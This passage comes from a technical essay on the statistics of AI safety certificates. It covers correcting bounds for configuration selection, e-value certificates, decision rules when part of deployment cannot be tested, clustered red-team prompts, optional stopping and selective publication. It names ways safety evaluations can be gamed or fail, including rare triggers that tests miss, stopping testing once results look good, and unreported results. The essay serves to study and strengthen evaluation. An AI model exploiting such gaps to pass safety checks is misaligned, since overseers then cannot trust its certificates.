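The last plan gives by far the tightest bound, though with 1,000 runs each the developer is more likely to choose a configuration that is not the safest. But in the two-safeguard example, every traced attack gives information about both safeguards, so splitting the 400 attacks in half would widen the margin from 1.96 to 2.33 (1.645 × √2) of the full-sample standard errors.

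*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) notes that researchers cannot always obtain two independent data sets, and that splitting one loses a lot of power when only a few observations carry the relevant information. Safety testing often has the second problem, because most episodes are harmless and a handful of failures may provide most of the evidence. Kuchibhotla and colleagues add that a researcher can try several random splits and report the most convenient one. A developer can do the same with fresh evaluations. If it runs five on one configuration and publishes the lowest of the five 95% bounds, that bound is too low 23% of the time.

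**A correction for the number of configurations.** *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) has the developer test, for each configuration, the hypothesis that its risk is above an acceptable level. The *p*-value is the probability of results at least as good as the observed ones if the risk were exactly at that level. With ten configurations and an overall error probability of 5%, the Bonferroni correction passes a configuration if its *p*-value is at most 0.5%. The chance that any unsafe configuration passes is then at most 5%, so the developer can release any passing configuration, including the one that the same data show to be most useful.

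Their method is for risks that the data identify, but a developer can adapt it to a worst-case claim by moving the threshold. Suppose the worst-case risk must not exceed 8%, and evaluation cannot reproduce 5% of deployment. In the worst case, all of that 5% is harmful, so the harm rate in the tested part must be at most (8% − 5%)/0.95, or 3.16%. At that rate, 1,900 tested episodes would contain 60 harmful ones on average, and the probability of 38 or fewer is about 0.1%. A configuration with 38 harmful episodes would therefore pass, even after correcting for tests of ten configurations. Point coverage is enough for each test because the configuration is fixed, and the correction accounts for choosing among the configurations.

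Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The developer orders the configurations before seeing the data, perhaps from most to least restrictive, then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe configuration can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5% because the order was fixed in advance. A poor order does not invalidate the result, but it may stop the process before it reaches the configurations the developer most wants to release.

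The Bonferroni correction makes intervals needlessly wide if most configurations had no real chance of being selected. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) corrects only for the options that could plausibly have been selected, given the data. If one option is far ahead, the method needs almost no correction. Han and McCloskey's hybrid method does something similar for partially identified outcomes. It starts from an interval that is valid for every possible choice, then tightens it using the developer's actual selection rule. In their simulations, its 95% intervals had coverage of 94% and 95%. In their analysis of the schooling and training data, the ordinary interval for the chosen policy's success rate ran from 32% to 78%, while the hybrid interval was lower but about as wide, from 28% to 73%.

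Andrews and Chen compare several of these methods on Arena, a public leaderboard that rates language models by users' preferences. Among all 394 models in August 2026, every method picked the same winner, and the certified ratings differed by at most four points, about the gap between first and second place. The methods disagreed when they compared openly available models with price taken into account. The model with the highest estimated value had a large standard error, so methods that rank models by their certified bound picked one with a more precise estimate and obtained a better guarantee. A developer who intends to publish a bound should likewise compare configurations by their bounds, since the one with the lowest observed harm rate may simply have had the fewest tests.

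The formula used for the bound can matter more than any of these corrections. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any harm rate and sample size. They acknowledge that it is very conservative and may force developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. With 2,000 runs of one configuration, Hoeffding's margin is 2.7 percentage points, while the normal approximation gives 0.5 at a harm rate of 2%. Correcting for ten configurations raises these margins to 3.6 and 0.8 points. A developer who uses Hoeffding's inequality could therefore shrink its margin far more by switching to an exact binomial bound than by proving that it needs only point coverage.

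## How much protection does a certificate give, and what other decision rules are there?

A valid 95% certificate can be too low in one evaluation in twenty, and in those evaluations the true risk can be anything up to the ceiling. A regulator who relies on certificates will want to know how much harm to expect on average, including when certificates fail.

### Expected loss when a certificate can fail

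Andrews and Chen consider a decision maker who knows little about the analysis except that the certificate is valid. They can adopt the recommended action or keep a safe default with a known loss C, and all losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose they adopt only when the certificate r̂ is at most C. If the certificate holds, adopting is no worse than the default. If it fails, which has a probability of at most α, the loss can be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the default. Therefore

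expected loss ≤ C + α(1 − C).

Suppose the default is an existing release that causes harm in 0.1% of episodes, so C = 0.1%. With α at 5%, the expected loss could be as high as 0.1% + 5% × 99.9%, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the default's risk. To lower the bound to 0.2%, α has to be about 0.1%.

No one can prove a tighter bound than this from α alone. A developer could ignore its tests and publish a bound chosen at random, 0 with probability 5% and 1 otherwise. This is a valid 95% certificate, since a bound of 1 is always true. If the new system causes harm in every episode, the regulator releases it 5% of the time and the expected loss is exactly 5.1%.

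A regulator who knows how the developer computed the bound can do much better. Suppose the tests are independent draws from all of deployment, and the developer gets a certificate below 0.1% only after 3,000 tests without a failure. A system with harm rate *q* passes with probability (1−q)^3000, so compared with the default it adds an expected risk of

(q − C)(1−q)^3000.

This is largest when *q* is about 0.13%, where it is only 0.0006 percentage points, because more dangerous systems almost never pass. The expected risk is therefore at most about 0.1006%, not 5.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the regulator knows about the test, so the regulator has good reason to demand the test design along with the bound.

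The bound of 5.1% also exceeds C, so someone who cares only about the worst case would always keep the default. Andrews and Chen therefore study a decision maker who weighs the worst case against their own beliefs, and who is optimistic enough to expect a system with a certificate slightly above C to be better than the default. The best policy for this decision maker may be never to adopt. Otherwise, it is to adopt for certain when r̂ is at most C, to adopt with a probability that may fall as r̂ rises above C, and to keep the default once r̂ is so high that their own beliefs favour it. The more weight they put on the worst case, the less often they adopt in the intermediate range.

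### Severe harms

For harms that vary in size, the largest possible loss M replaces the ceiling of 1, and the bound becomes C + α(M − C). If the default has an expected cost of $1 million and the worst outcome would cost $10 billion, a 95% certificate only limits the expected loss to about $501 million. Limiting it to $2 million would require an α of about 0.01%.

If no test fails, the number of tests required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Certifying a harm rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests at an α of 5% and about 6,900 at 0.1%, so a fiftyfold reduction in α requires only 2.3 times as many tests. But α covers only bad luck in sampling. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in the test software hid the failures, the certificate is wrong far more often than 0.1% of the time, and running more tests with the same software will not help.

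Andrews and Chen describe how an analyst who can measure losses in money can back a bound by offering insurance before anyone sees the data. The analyst charges a premium of α for each unit of cover and pays out if the true loss exceeds the bound. An honest analyst does not lose money on average. For a 95% certificate, a developer would charge five cents per dollar of cover. This is difficult to apply to severe harms because someone has to establish the true risk before the policy can pay out.

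### Certificates from e-values

Andrews and Chen's second kind of certificate does not require a ceiling on losses. It uses **e-values**, which they explain as the payoff of a bet. For each deployment model θ, someone stakes one dollar against θ and receives e(θ), which depends on the test results, is never negative and averages at most one dollar if θ is true. A large payoff is therefore evidence against θ. The bound for configuration *a* is

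r̂ = max over θ of R(a, θ) / e(θ),

so models that the data contradict count for less. For the true θ, r̂ is at least R(a, θ)/e(θ), which means that the ratio of the true risk to the bound is at most e(θ). Over repeated evaluations, this ratio averages at most 1.

Suppose the regulator adopts only when r̂ is at most C. The loss from adopting is the ratio times r̂, which is at most the ratio times C, so adopting contributes at most C to the expected loss. Keeping the default contributes at most another C. The expected loss is therefore at most 2C, however large the worst possible loss is. When C is 0.1%, this bound is 0.2%, the same bound that required an α of 0.1% before.

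Let e(q) be 1/(1−q)^n if all *n* tests succeed and zero otherwise. Its average is exactly 1 if *q* is the true harm rate. If all the tests succeed, r̂ is the largest value of q(1−q)^n over all *q*, which is roughly 0.37/n. So 368 tests without a failure are enough for a bound below 0.1% and an expected loss below 0.2%.

The drawback of that saving is that a system with a harm rate of 0.27% passes 368 tests about 37% of the time, and each time its risk is nearly three times the published bound. The guarantee tolerates frequent small errors because it limits only the average ratio of risk to published bound. Getting a 95% guarantee from it requires multiplying the bound by 20, since a ratio that averages at most 1 can reach 20 in at most 5% of evaluations. In Andrews and Chen's comparison of 394 language models on the Arena leaderboard, the ordinary 95% certificate for how far the recommended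 model might fall short of the best was 20.5 rating points, and the e-value certificate was 7.3. They caution that the two guarantees differ; as a 95% bound, the 7.3 would become 146.

E-values do not solve missing identification. If testing cannot reach 2% of deployment, a system that is perfect in tests and harmful throughout that 2% always gets a clean record, so the bound after a clean record must be at least 2%. If harm there has no upper limit, the bound is infinite.

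### Where the confidence level comes from

The conventional 5% level does not depend on how bad an error would be in a particular decision. Manski makes this objection to hypothesis tests in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, since they limit the probability of an error without regard to its size. For a choice between two actions, the expected regret is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by how much worse it is. Suppose a developer wrongly replaces a safeguard 40% of the time when the new one is 0.1 percentage points worse, and 2% of the time when it is 10 points worse. The expected regret is 0.04 points in the first case and 0.2 points in the second, but a test at the 5% level would allow only the second error rate.

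Manski extends the objection to confidence regions and expects that it will be productive to stop fixing their coverage probability in advance. Following the statistician Abraham Wald, he proposes judging the whole rule for turning data into action by the average welfare it produces in each state the decision maker considers possible. The calculation for 3,000 clean tests is a small example, because it gives the expected risk of a release rule for every *q*. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov found in their work on medical trials that choosing the treatment with the better average outcome always came much closer to the best possible decision than choosing by conventional tests.

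Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, reports a result for missing data that fits the running example. The task is to predict an average between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. If a share *p* of the population is observable and the researcher samples N members of it, the midpoint of the estimated interval has a maximum regret of

¼ [ p²/N + (1−p)² ].

For p = 0.95 and N = 1,900, this is 0.00074, equivalent to an error of 2.7 percentage points. Even with unlimited tests, the error would be 2.5 points. The developer would predict a risk of 4.4%, the middle of the interval from 1.9% to 6.9%, and nobody would have to choose a confidence level.

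The choice of α can also matter less than it seems. Andrews and Chen examine a treatment whose estimated benefit is normally distributed. If the loss is the negative of the benefit, the best certified decision is to treat only when a one-sided test at level α rejects the hypothesis of no benefit. If the loss is regret, acting on the usual two-sided interval means treating whenever the estimate is positive, whatever α is. Suppose a new safeguard lowers the harm rate by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. At the 5% level, a developer would not adopt the safeguard under the first rule but would adopt it under the second, with a certified regret of at most 0.29 points.

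Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, derive a test's significance level from the choice between recommending a policy now and waiting for more data. The test that minimizes maximum regret has a level that depends on the cost and precision of the additional data. They recommend reporting an "A-value", the cost of waiting at which the two options break even. Calculating it requires only an estimate and its standard error. A developer could use it to decide whether to delay a release, provided the additional data come from conditions that matter for the decision.

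Manski himself notes, in favour of conventional certificates, that different institutions often do the research and make the decisions. Planners who see only published inferences, such as a regulator who receives a bound but no transcripts, cannot apply a rule that starts from the raw data. The rules that Wald's theory recommends are also often too hard to compute.

### Maxmin and minimax regret

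The maxmin and minimax-regret rules led to the same choice for Henry and Onatski's planner, but they can give different answers about whether to release a system at all. The numbers in this table are benefits net of harm.

| Action | Untested episodes are safe | Untested episodes are harmful | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Release | 8 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

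Under the maxmin rule, the developer withholds the system, because releasing it could lead to a loss of 2 and withholding it leads to none. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer releases it, because withholding a safe system would forgo a benefit of 8, while releasing a harmful one would lead to a loss of only 2. If the developer can release the system to only some users, releasing it to 80% of them minimizes the largest regret, which is then 1.6 under either model.

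Minimax regret also leads to caution when the potential harm is large. If the harmful case caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 2, the largest regret from a full release would be 1,000, and minimax regret would also favour withholding the system. If partial release were allowed, the best share to release under this rule would be 0.8%. The two rules give sharply different recommendations only when the benefit at stake is large relative to the harm.

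Economists have long objected that maxmin can make evidence useless, a complaint that Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) trace to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 objection to its "ultrapessimism". Their paper, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, proves that, under a mild condition, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal under maxmin. Suppose the status quo has a known value of zero and the new policy is harmful in at least one possible state. Random error will sometimes make the data look good even in that state, so any rule that adopts the policy when the data look good has a negative average value there. Never adopting the policy guarantees zero, which is a better worst case.

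This result concerns maxmin over all the states possible before testing. A developer who applies maxmin to a confidence region does respond to data, because good results remove harmful models from the region, but they accept a probability α that the region is wrong. The objection still applies when part of deployment is untested, because no number of tests removes the worst models for that part from the region. For example, if 2% of deployment cannot be tested and the default has a risk of 0.1%, a rule based on the worst case always keeps the default.

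The theorem applies only if the status quo reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its worst outcome in states where the new policy is no improvement. A constant status quo always satisfies this condition. But withholding a system may do the most harm exactly when the system would have helped, for example by finding security flaws before attackers did, and then the theorem does not apply. Maxmin also does not always favour inaction when the developer has to choose among safeguards, as the earlier choice between two narrow filters and a general one shows.

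### Beliefs about the untested part

A Bayesian developer would assign a probability to each deployment model and minimise the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. With complete data, developers who start from different beliefs usually come to agree as the tests accumulate, but with partial identification they may never agree. In the running example, unlimited testing gives an expected risk of 1.9% plus 5% times the harm rate the developer expects in the untested part. That is 2.0% for a developer who expects a harm rate of 2% there and 4.4% for one who expects 50%. If the default has a risk of 3%, the first will always release and the second never will.

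Giacomini and Kitagawa (2018), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, locate the disagreement by splitting the prior into two parts. Data can update only the first part, which concerns the quantities that determine the distribution of the data. The second part describes beliefs about everything else given those quantities. They keep a single prior for the first part and allow every possible prior for the second. This gives a set of posterior distributions, from which they report the range of posterior means and the lowest and highest posterior probability of any claim.

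In the running example, suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior on the tested harm rate. After 38 harmful episodes in 1,900, the posterior mean of the overall risk ranges from about 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on beliefs about the untested part. The posterior probability that the risk is at most 7.5% is at least 95% whatever those beliefs are, but the probability that it is at most 5% ranges from 0 to practically 100%.

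This method also gives set coverage if the identified set is convex. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that their 95% region then covers the whole set in 95% of large samples. This guarantee is pointwise, not uniform.

A set of priors does not determine which action to take. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) compares two developers who use the same set. One commits to a rule before seeing the data, and the other waits for the data and then picks the action with the smallest maximum expected regret. They generally choose differently, and randomising can be optimal for both.

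### Optimal rules under partial identification

For each action, Christensen and colleagues calculate the largest risk or regret over the identified set, as if the quantities that the data identify were known. They then average this maximum over the sampling uncertainty in those quantities, using either a Bayesian posterior or the bootstrap, which re-estimates the quantities on resampled data. The decision maker picks the action with the lowest average. This rule needs no confidence level and no prior on what the data don't identify.

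A simpler method is to plug the estimates into the formula for the worst case and ignore their errors. In the basic running example, the two methods give almost the same answer because the upper end, 0.95μ + 5%, is linear in μ. They can differ when the bound is the smaller of two numbers. Suppose two separate arguments each give an estimated ceiling of 5% on the risk, with independent standard errors of 0.5 points. The plug-in figure is 5%, but the smaller of the two true ceilings averages about 4.7%, so a developer comparing this system with a default at 4.8% would make a different decision depending on the method. Christensen and colleagues prove that any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples is suboptimal by their criterion. When they applied their rule to 14 trials of job-training programmes, it led to different decisions from the plug-in rule for some groups of people.

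Montiel Olea and colleagues keep the stricter aim of minimising the largest expected regret over everything unknown, including the sampling distribution. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. They first find that with normally distributed data and partial identification, every rule is admissible, even one that ignores the data, so admissibility can't narrow the choice. This is because when the new policy could be either good or bad under the same data distribution, a rule that adopts it more often does better in one case and worse in the other.

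Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, illustrate minimax regret with an estimate Y of a policy's benefit. It has standard error σ, and the true benefit may differ from the measured one by up to *k* in either direction. If *k* is at most σ√(π/2), about 1.25 standard errors, the best rule is to adopt the policy whenever Y is positive. If *k* is larger, there are infinitely many optimal rules. One adopts the policy for a share of the population equal to

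Φ( Y / √(2k²/π − σ²) ).

Suppose evaluation cannot reproduce 2.5% of episodes, so the untested episodes could change the benefit of a new safeguard by 2.5 percentage points either way. The tested episodes show a one-point reduction in overall risk, with a standard error of 0.31. The true reduction is between about −1.5 and 3.5 points, and the decision rules lead to very different choices.

| Rule | Share of users who get the new safeguard |
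|---|---|
| Maxmin over all possible states | 0% |
| Best worst case over a 95% region | 0% |
| Average of the largest regret, all or nothing (Christensen and colleagues) | 100% |
| Minimax regret, formula above | 69% |
| Minimax regret, least randomising version | 70% |
| A prior that is symmetric around no change from the untested part | 100% |

The two minimax-regret rules give nearly the same answer here, but they can differ more in other cases. If the measured reduction were 2.6 points, the new safeguard would be better even in the worst case. Everyone would then get it under the least randomising rule, but 9% of users still would not under the formula. In the example plotted in Montiel Olea and colleagues' earlier paper, the least randomising rule has the smaller worst-case regret for almost every measured benefit.

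Partial release makes sense only if harm is proportional to the number of users. This is plausible for bad advice, but one user may be enough to steal a dangerous capability.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the plug-in method when the sample is so large that lack of identification is practically the only problem. An AI developer that has run thousands of tests but cannot test several per cent of deployment is usually in that situation. Its choice of decision rule then matters far more than how it handles sampling error.

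### Prediction sets

A confidence region covers an unknown deployment model, while a **prediction set** covers a single future outcome, such as what will happen if an AI agent runs a particular command. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that choosing the action with the best worst case over a suitable 95% prediction set is optimal for someone who wants the highest benefit they can guarantee with 95% probability. Such a person does not care how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes are.

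Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider someone who does care. If all they know is that the outcome lies in the set with probability at least 1−α, the largest possible expected loss from an action is

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term is zero if the losses outside are no larger. With a worst loss of C inside and 1 outside, this is Andrews and Chen's C + α(1 − C).

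The penalty can reverse a decision. Suppose a company can let an agent's command run automatically or send it to a human reviewer. The loss from automatic approval is at most 1 for outcomes in the 95% set but 1,000 if the command deletes a database, an outcome outside the set. The loss from review is at most 5 inside the set and 10 outside. Automatic approval is better if only outcomes in the set count, but with the penalty its worst-case expected loss is about 51, compared with 5.25 for review. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets that reach the stated coverage for every kind of case. That is generally impossible to guarantee, so their practical method guarantees the coverage only on average over cases. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, the method still reduced critical mistakes, most of all when errors outside the set caused large losses.

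Often the outcome also depends on the action. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study a decision maker who has a separate prediction set for each action and picks the action whose set has the best worst case. Even if each set covers its own outcome 95% of the time, the chosen set can fail 10% of the time, because a set may look most attractive exactly when it fails, as with the earlier bounds for two safeguards. Zheng and Jin instead require the chosen action's set to cover that action's outcome 95% of the time, which they call policy-coupled coverage. They prove that the best sets of this kind support decisions as good as those from sets that meet the stronger requirement of coverage under every possible policy. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, their method gave better results than existing ones and kept the promised coverage.

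Even this guarantee is an average over all decisions. If the company approves commands automatically in 10% of cases, half of those approvals could have outcomes outside the set while the overall failure rate stayed at 5%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore requires coverage separately among the cases where the decision maker chooses each action, so a 95% guarantee would apply to the automatic approvals themselves.

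## What goes wrong when test cases are not independent draws from deployment?

Every confidence region so far relies on treating the evaluation results as repeated draws from a stable process. In the running example, this requires four assumptions. Let Y_i be 1 if tested episode *i* is harmful and 0 if not, and let μ be the harm rate in the part of deployment that evaluation can reproduce.

- Each tested episode is as likely to be harmful as a random episode from that part of deployment, so P(Y_i = 1) = μ.
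- The outcomes are independent, so one harmful episode doesn't change the probability of harm in any other.
- The developer fixes the number of episodes and the formula for the bound before seeing any results.
- The developer publishes the bound whatever it turns out to be.

The 95% guarantee depends on all four conditions. Dependence between episodes makes the correct region wider, and unrepresentative episodes shift it. If the results decide when testing stops or what gets published, the 95% applies to a procedure the developer did not follow.

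The confidence interval also depends on what the developer imagines repeating. If the same 1,900 prompts were rerun, only the system's randomness would change the results, while with new prompts the choice of prompts would change them too. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the US standards agency's 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for the wider set are longer because they also account for chance in the choice of benchmark questions. A risk certificate needs these longer intervals because users will send different prompts from those in the benchmark.

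### Prompts that share a template

Evaluators often write a modest number of templates and generate many prompts from each. A system that fails on one version of a template will probably fail on others. Let *m* be the number of episodes per template, ρ the correlation between two outcomes from the same template, and σ² the variance of a single outcome. Each episode shares its template with m−1 others, and each of these adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average over *n* episodes is therefore

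(σ²/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the **design effect**. Dividing *n* by it gives the number of independent episodes that would provide about the same information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting the design effect with every safety benchmark.

Suppose the 1,900 episodes come from 95 templates, with 20 episodes per template and a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the episodes are about as informative as 284 independent ones. The standard error of the overall risk rises from 0.31 to 0.79 percentage points, and the point region grows from 1.4%–7.4% to 0.6%–8.2%. A developer who ignored the templates would publish the shorter region, which would cover a true risk at either end of the identified interval only about 74% of the time. The developer's region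 for the whole interval would cover it only 55% of the time.

Running more versions of the same templates hardly helps. Ten times as many episodes from the 95 templates would raise the effective number from 284 to 313, and no number of episodes could raise it above 95/0.3, or about 317. It would rise to about 2,840 with ten times as many templates and the same number of episodes per template.

For a clean record, Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the binomial formula, because the formula counts independent trials and the effective number may not be a whole number. A better method is the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. If 3,000 tests, 20 from each of 150 templates, produce no failures and are independent, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial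 bound is 0.35%, while the binomial formula with the effective number gives 0.67%. The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, though, because without failures there is no way to see whether they cluster. At the extreme, where each template either always fails or never does, there are only 150 independent tests and the bound is 2.0%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmark results with known success rates to measure how often different intervals contained the true rate (their coverage). Even with 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal approximation had coverage of only 92.5%. For small clustered benchmarks, coverage was also too low with the usual correction, which estimates the extra variance from pairs of results in the same cluster. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage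 at every sample size. The comparison favours that method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that it assumes. When they used other distributions, its coverage was generally at least as high as that of the ordinary intervals.

Published results may lack the detail needed for any correction. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the system answered each prompt five times. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the number was between 4 and 20, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%.

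### Prompts written by experts

The design effect corrects the width of the region, but only if the templates are a random sample of what users do. Experts usually write them to provoke failures or to cover a list of dangers. The region may then be centred on the wrong harm rate, and a larger sample will narrow it without correcting that error.

The standard repair is **weighting**, which the developer can also use to adapt old tests to a new mix of users. It averages the harm rates of different kinds of episode by their shares of deployment. The same 38 failures in 1,900 episodes can lead to very different results:

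| Test suite | Harmful episodes | Deployment mix | Identified interval after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 misuse attempts, 950 ordinary requests | 36 and 2 | 1% misuse | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| 100 long tasks, 1,800 short ones | 18 and 20 | 50% long tasks | 9.1% to 14.1% |

Without weighting, both suites would give the earlier range of 1.9% to 6.9%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise when it relies heavily on a small group. In the second row, half the estimate depends on 100 episodes, and the standard error of the tested harm rate rises from 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

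Weighting requires reliable figures for the deployment mix, and it assumes that the expert prompts of each kind are typical of that kind. If experts picked the hardest misuse attempts they could think of, the weighted estimate will still overstate the risk, even if misuse has the right weight.

A clean test record puts no upper limit on the deployment harm rate if harmful inputs, like Srivastava's triggers, can be arbitrarily rare in tests but common in deployment. The developer can get a limit by assuming that no kind of episode is more than *c* times as common in deployment as in the tests. The deployment harm rate is then at most *c* times the test harm rate. With 3,000 independent clean tests and a *c* of 10, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. With 38 failures in 1,900 tests and the same *c*, it rises from 2.5% to 25%, which is hardly useful.

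Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chat queries. Benchmark prompts had a text similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Sampling real conversations avoids the problem for the traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues compared their replay of randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had previously caused misbehaviour. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is little better than chance. The selected prompts may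 still be better at finding rare failures, which a random sample of ordinary traffic would mostly miss.

### Stopping and steering by results

Suppose a developer wants to certify a harm rate below 0.1% in the tested part, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. It keeps testing until the latest 3,000 tests contain no failure, then reports only those. Any system that sometimes behaves harmlessly will eventually pass. A system with a harm rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, needs about 200,000 tests on average, which is feasible for a company that replays over a million conversations.

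Less blatant versions are common. An evaluator may look at the results every few hundred episodes and stop once they seem clear enough. If the developer in the running example looks five times at equal intervals, at least one of the five 95% intervals for the tested harm rate misses the true value in about 14% of evaluations. This share approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. If the evaluator had no rule for when to stop, the 95% has no meaning because there is no definite procedure to repeat.

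A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the truth together with probability at least 1−α. The developer can then look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction based on Hoeffding's inequality. It allots an error probability of 6α/(π²n²) to the look after *n* episodes, and these shares add up to α over all *n*. The margin is

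b_n = √( log(2/α_n) / 2n ), with α_n = 6α/(π²n²).

With α at 5%, this protection is expensive after 1,900 episodes:

| When the developer may look | Margin for the tested harm rate | Upper end for the overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 0.5 points | 7.4% |
| Five times, planned in advance | 0.7 points | 7.6% |
| After every episode | 7.1 points | 13.7% |

The middle row uses the normal approximation, as the top row does, with an error probability of 1% for each of the five looks. Much of the increase in the last row comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which would give a margin of 3.1 points even for a single look. A developer should plan its looks if it can.

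For rare harms, the e-values described earlier work better. Suppose the developer bets $1 against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 0.1%. Each harmless test multiplies the stake by about 1.0008, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.2. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop and certify once the stake reaches $20, which takes about 3,740 tests if none are harmful, or about 5,750 if one is. A developer cannot erase a harmful result by starting over, because that result has already reduced the stake.

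This bet still requires random draws from the tested part of deployment, but testers often follow up whatever looks promising instead. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to control errors under any sampling and stopping scheme, including unknown ones. What a large payoff shows depends on the hypothesis being tested. The hypothesis that no prompt causes harm more than 0.1% of the time restricts every prompt. A bet against it is therefore fair however the tester picks the next prompt, and a large payoff is valid evidence of danger. The hypothesis that the average harm rate in deployment is at least 0.1% doesn't restrict any single prompt. A tester who drifted towards easy prompts could win a bet against it even if the system was dangerous, so the payoff would not be evidence of safety.

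To certify safety with adaptive testing, the developer needs to control how it picks each prompt. *CELEUS* (2026) selects items from a fixed pool and uses each draw to compute an estimate that equals the pool's true risk on average, whatever the earlier results were. It then uses a betting argument to construct a confidence sequence for that risk. The developer has to stop changing the system before drawing the pool, and the pool still has to represent deployment.

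Such control is seldom possible with human attackers. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, as one trial. Another trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. A single trial can still be informative. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers those odds by only a third. To find out how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous systems, developers have to run it against a system known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that they almost never report the result.

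The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops testing once the estimate is precise enough, relying on the Bayesian principle that a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, not on why testing ended. But such a posterior does not provide a certificate with a fixed error rate. If the true harm rate is exactly at the limit, a developer who tests long enough will eventually have a posterior probability above 95% that it is below the limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions. Early stopping also requires a random order of test items, and the evaluation software Inspect does not shuffle them by default. If the dangerous topics come last, a developer who stops early may never reach them.

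### Results that nobody publishes

A developer can follow the right procedure in each evaluation and still mislead readers by publishing only some of the results. The developer could correct for picking the lowest of several bounds, but readers who see a single bound cannot tell how many there were, so they cannot attach any probability to it.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much room researchers have to select a result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen, in 2,430 versions of an experiment that differed in the models, prompts, questions and treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have published any of these conclusions. In safety research, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026)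 found that the choice of scoring method alone can create or reverse an apparent finding. Unlike picking a lucky sample, changing the scoring method changes what counts as harm, so the region may cover a different quantity.

The usual remedy is **preregistration**, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers list exact system versions, complete prompts, the grader's instructions and rules for handling refusals. They also report how many prompts they tried beforehand, since they may have chosen the registered prompt because it gave the result they wanted. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

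Williams and colleagues are an exception. They registered three hypotheses about their replay method. One was that it would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming no change since the previous release. They reported that the data did not support this (p = 0.66). Their other comparison, with the selected prompts, favoured the method (p = 0.047), and without registration they could have published only that one. Their registration had a gap, however, because the predictions included a change they made to the method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the production results they were predicting.

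Preregistering a study does not correct for unrepresentative prompts. AI experiments are also cheap enough that a developer can run the whole study privately and then register the version that worked, and disclosure of earlier trials depends on the developer's honesty. Testing may also reveal a new kind of failure that the registered plan did not cover. The developer should still report it, but the registered guarantee does not apply to any rate calculated for that failure from the same data.

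### Tasks with several steps

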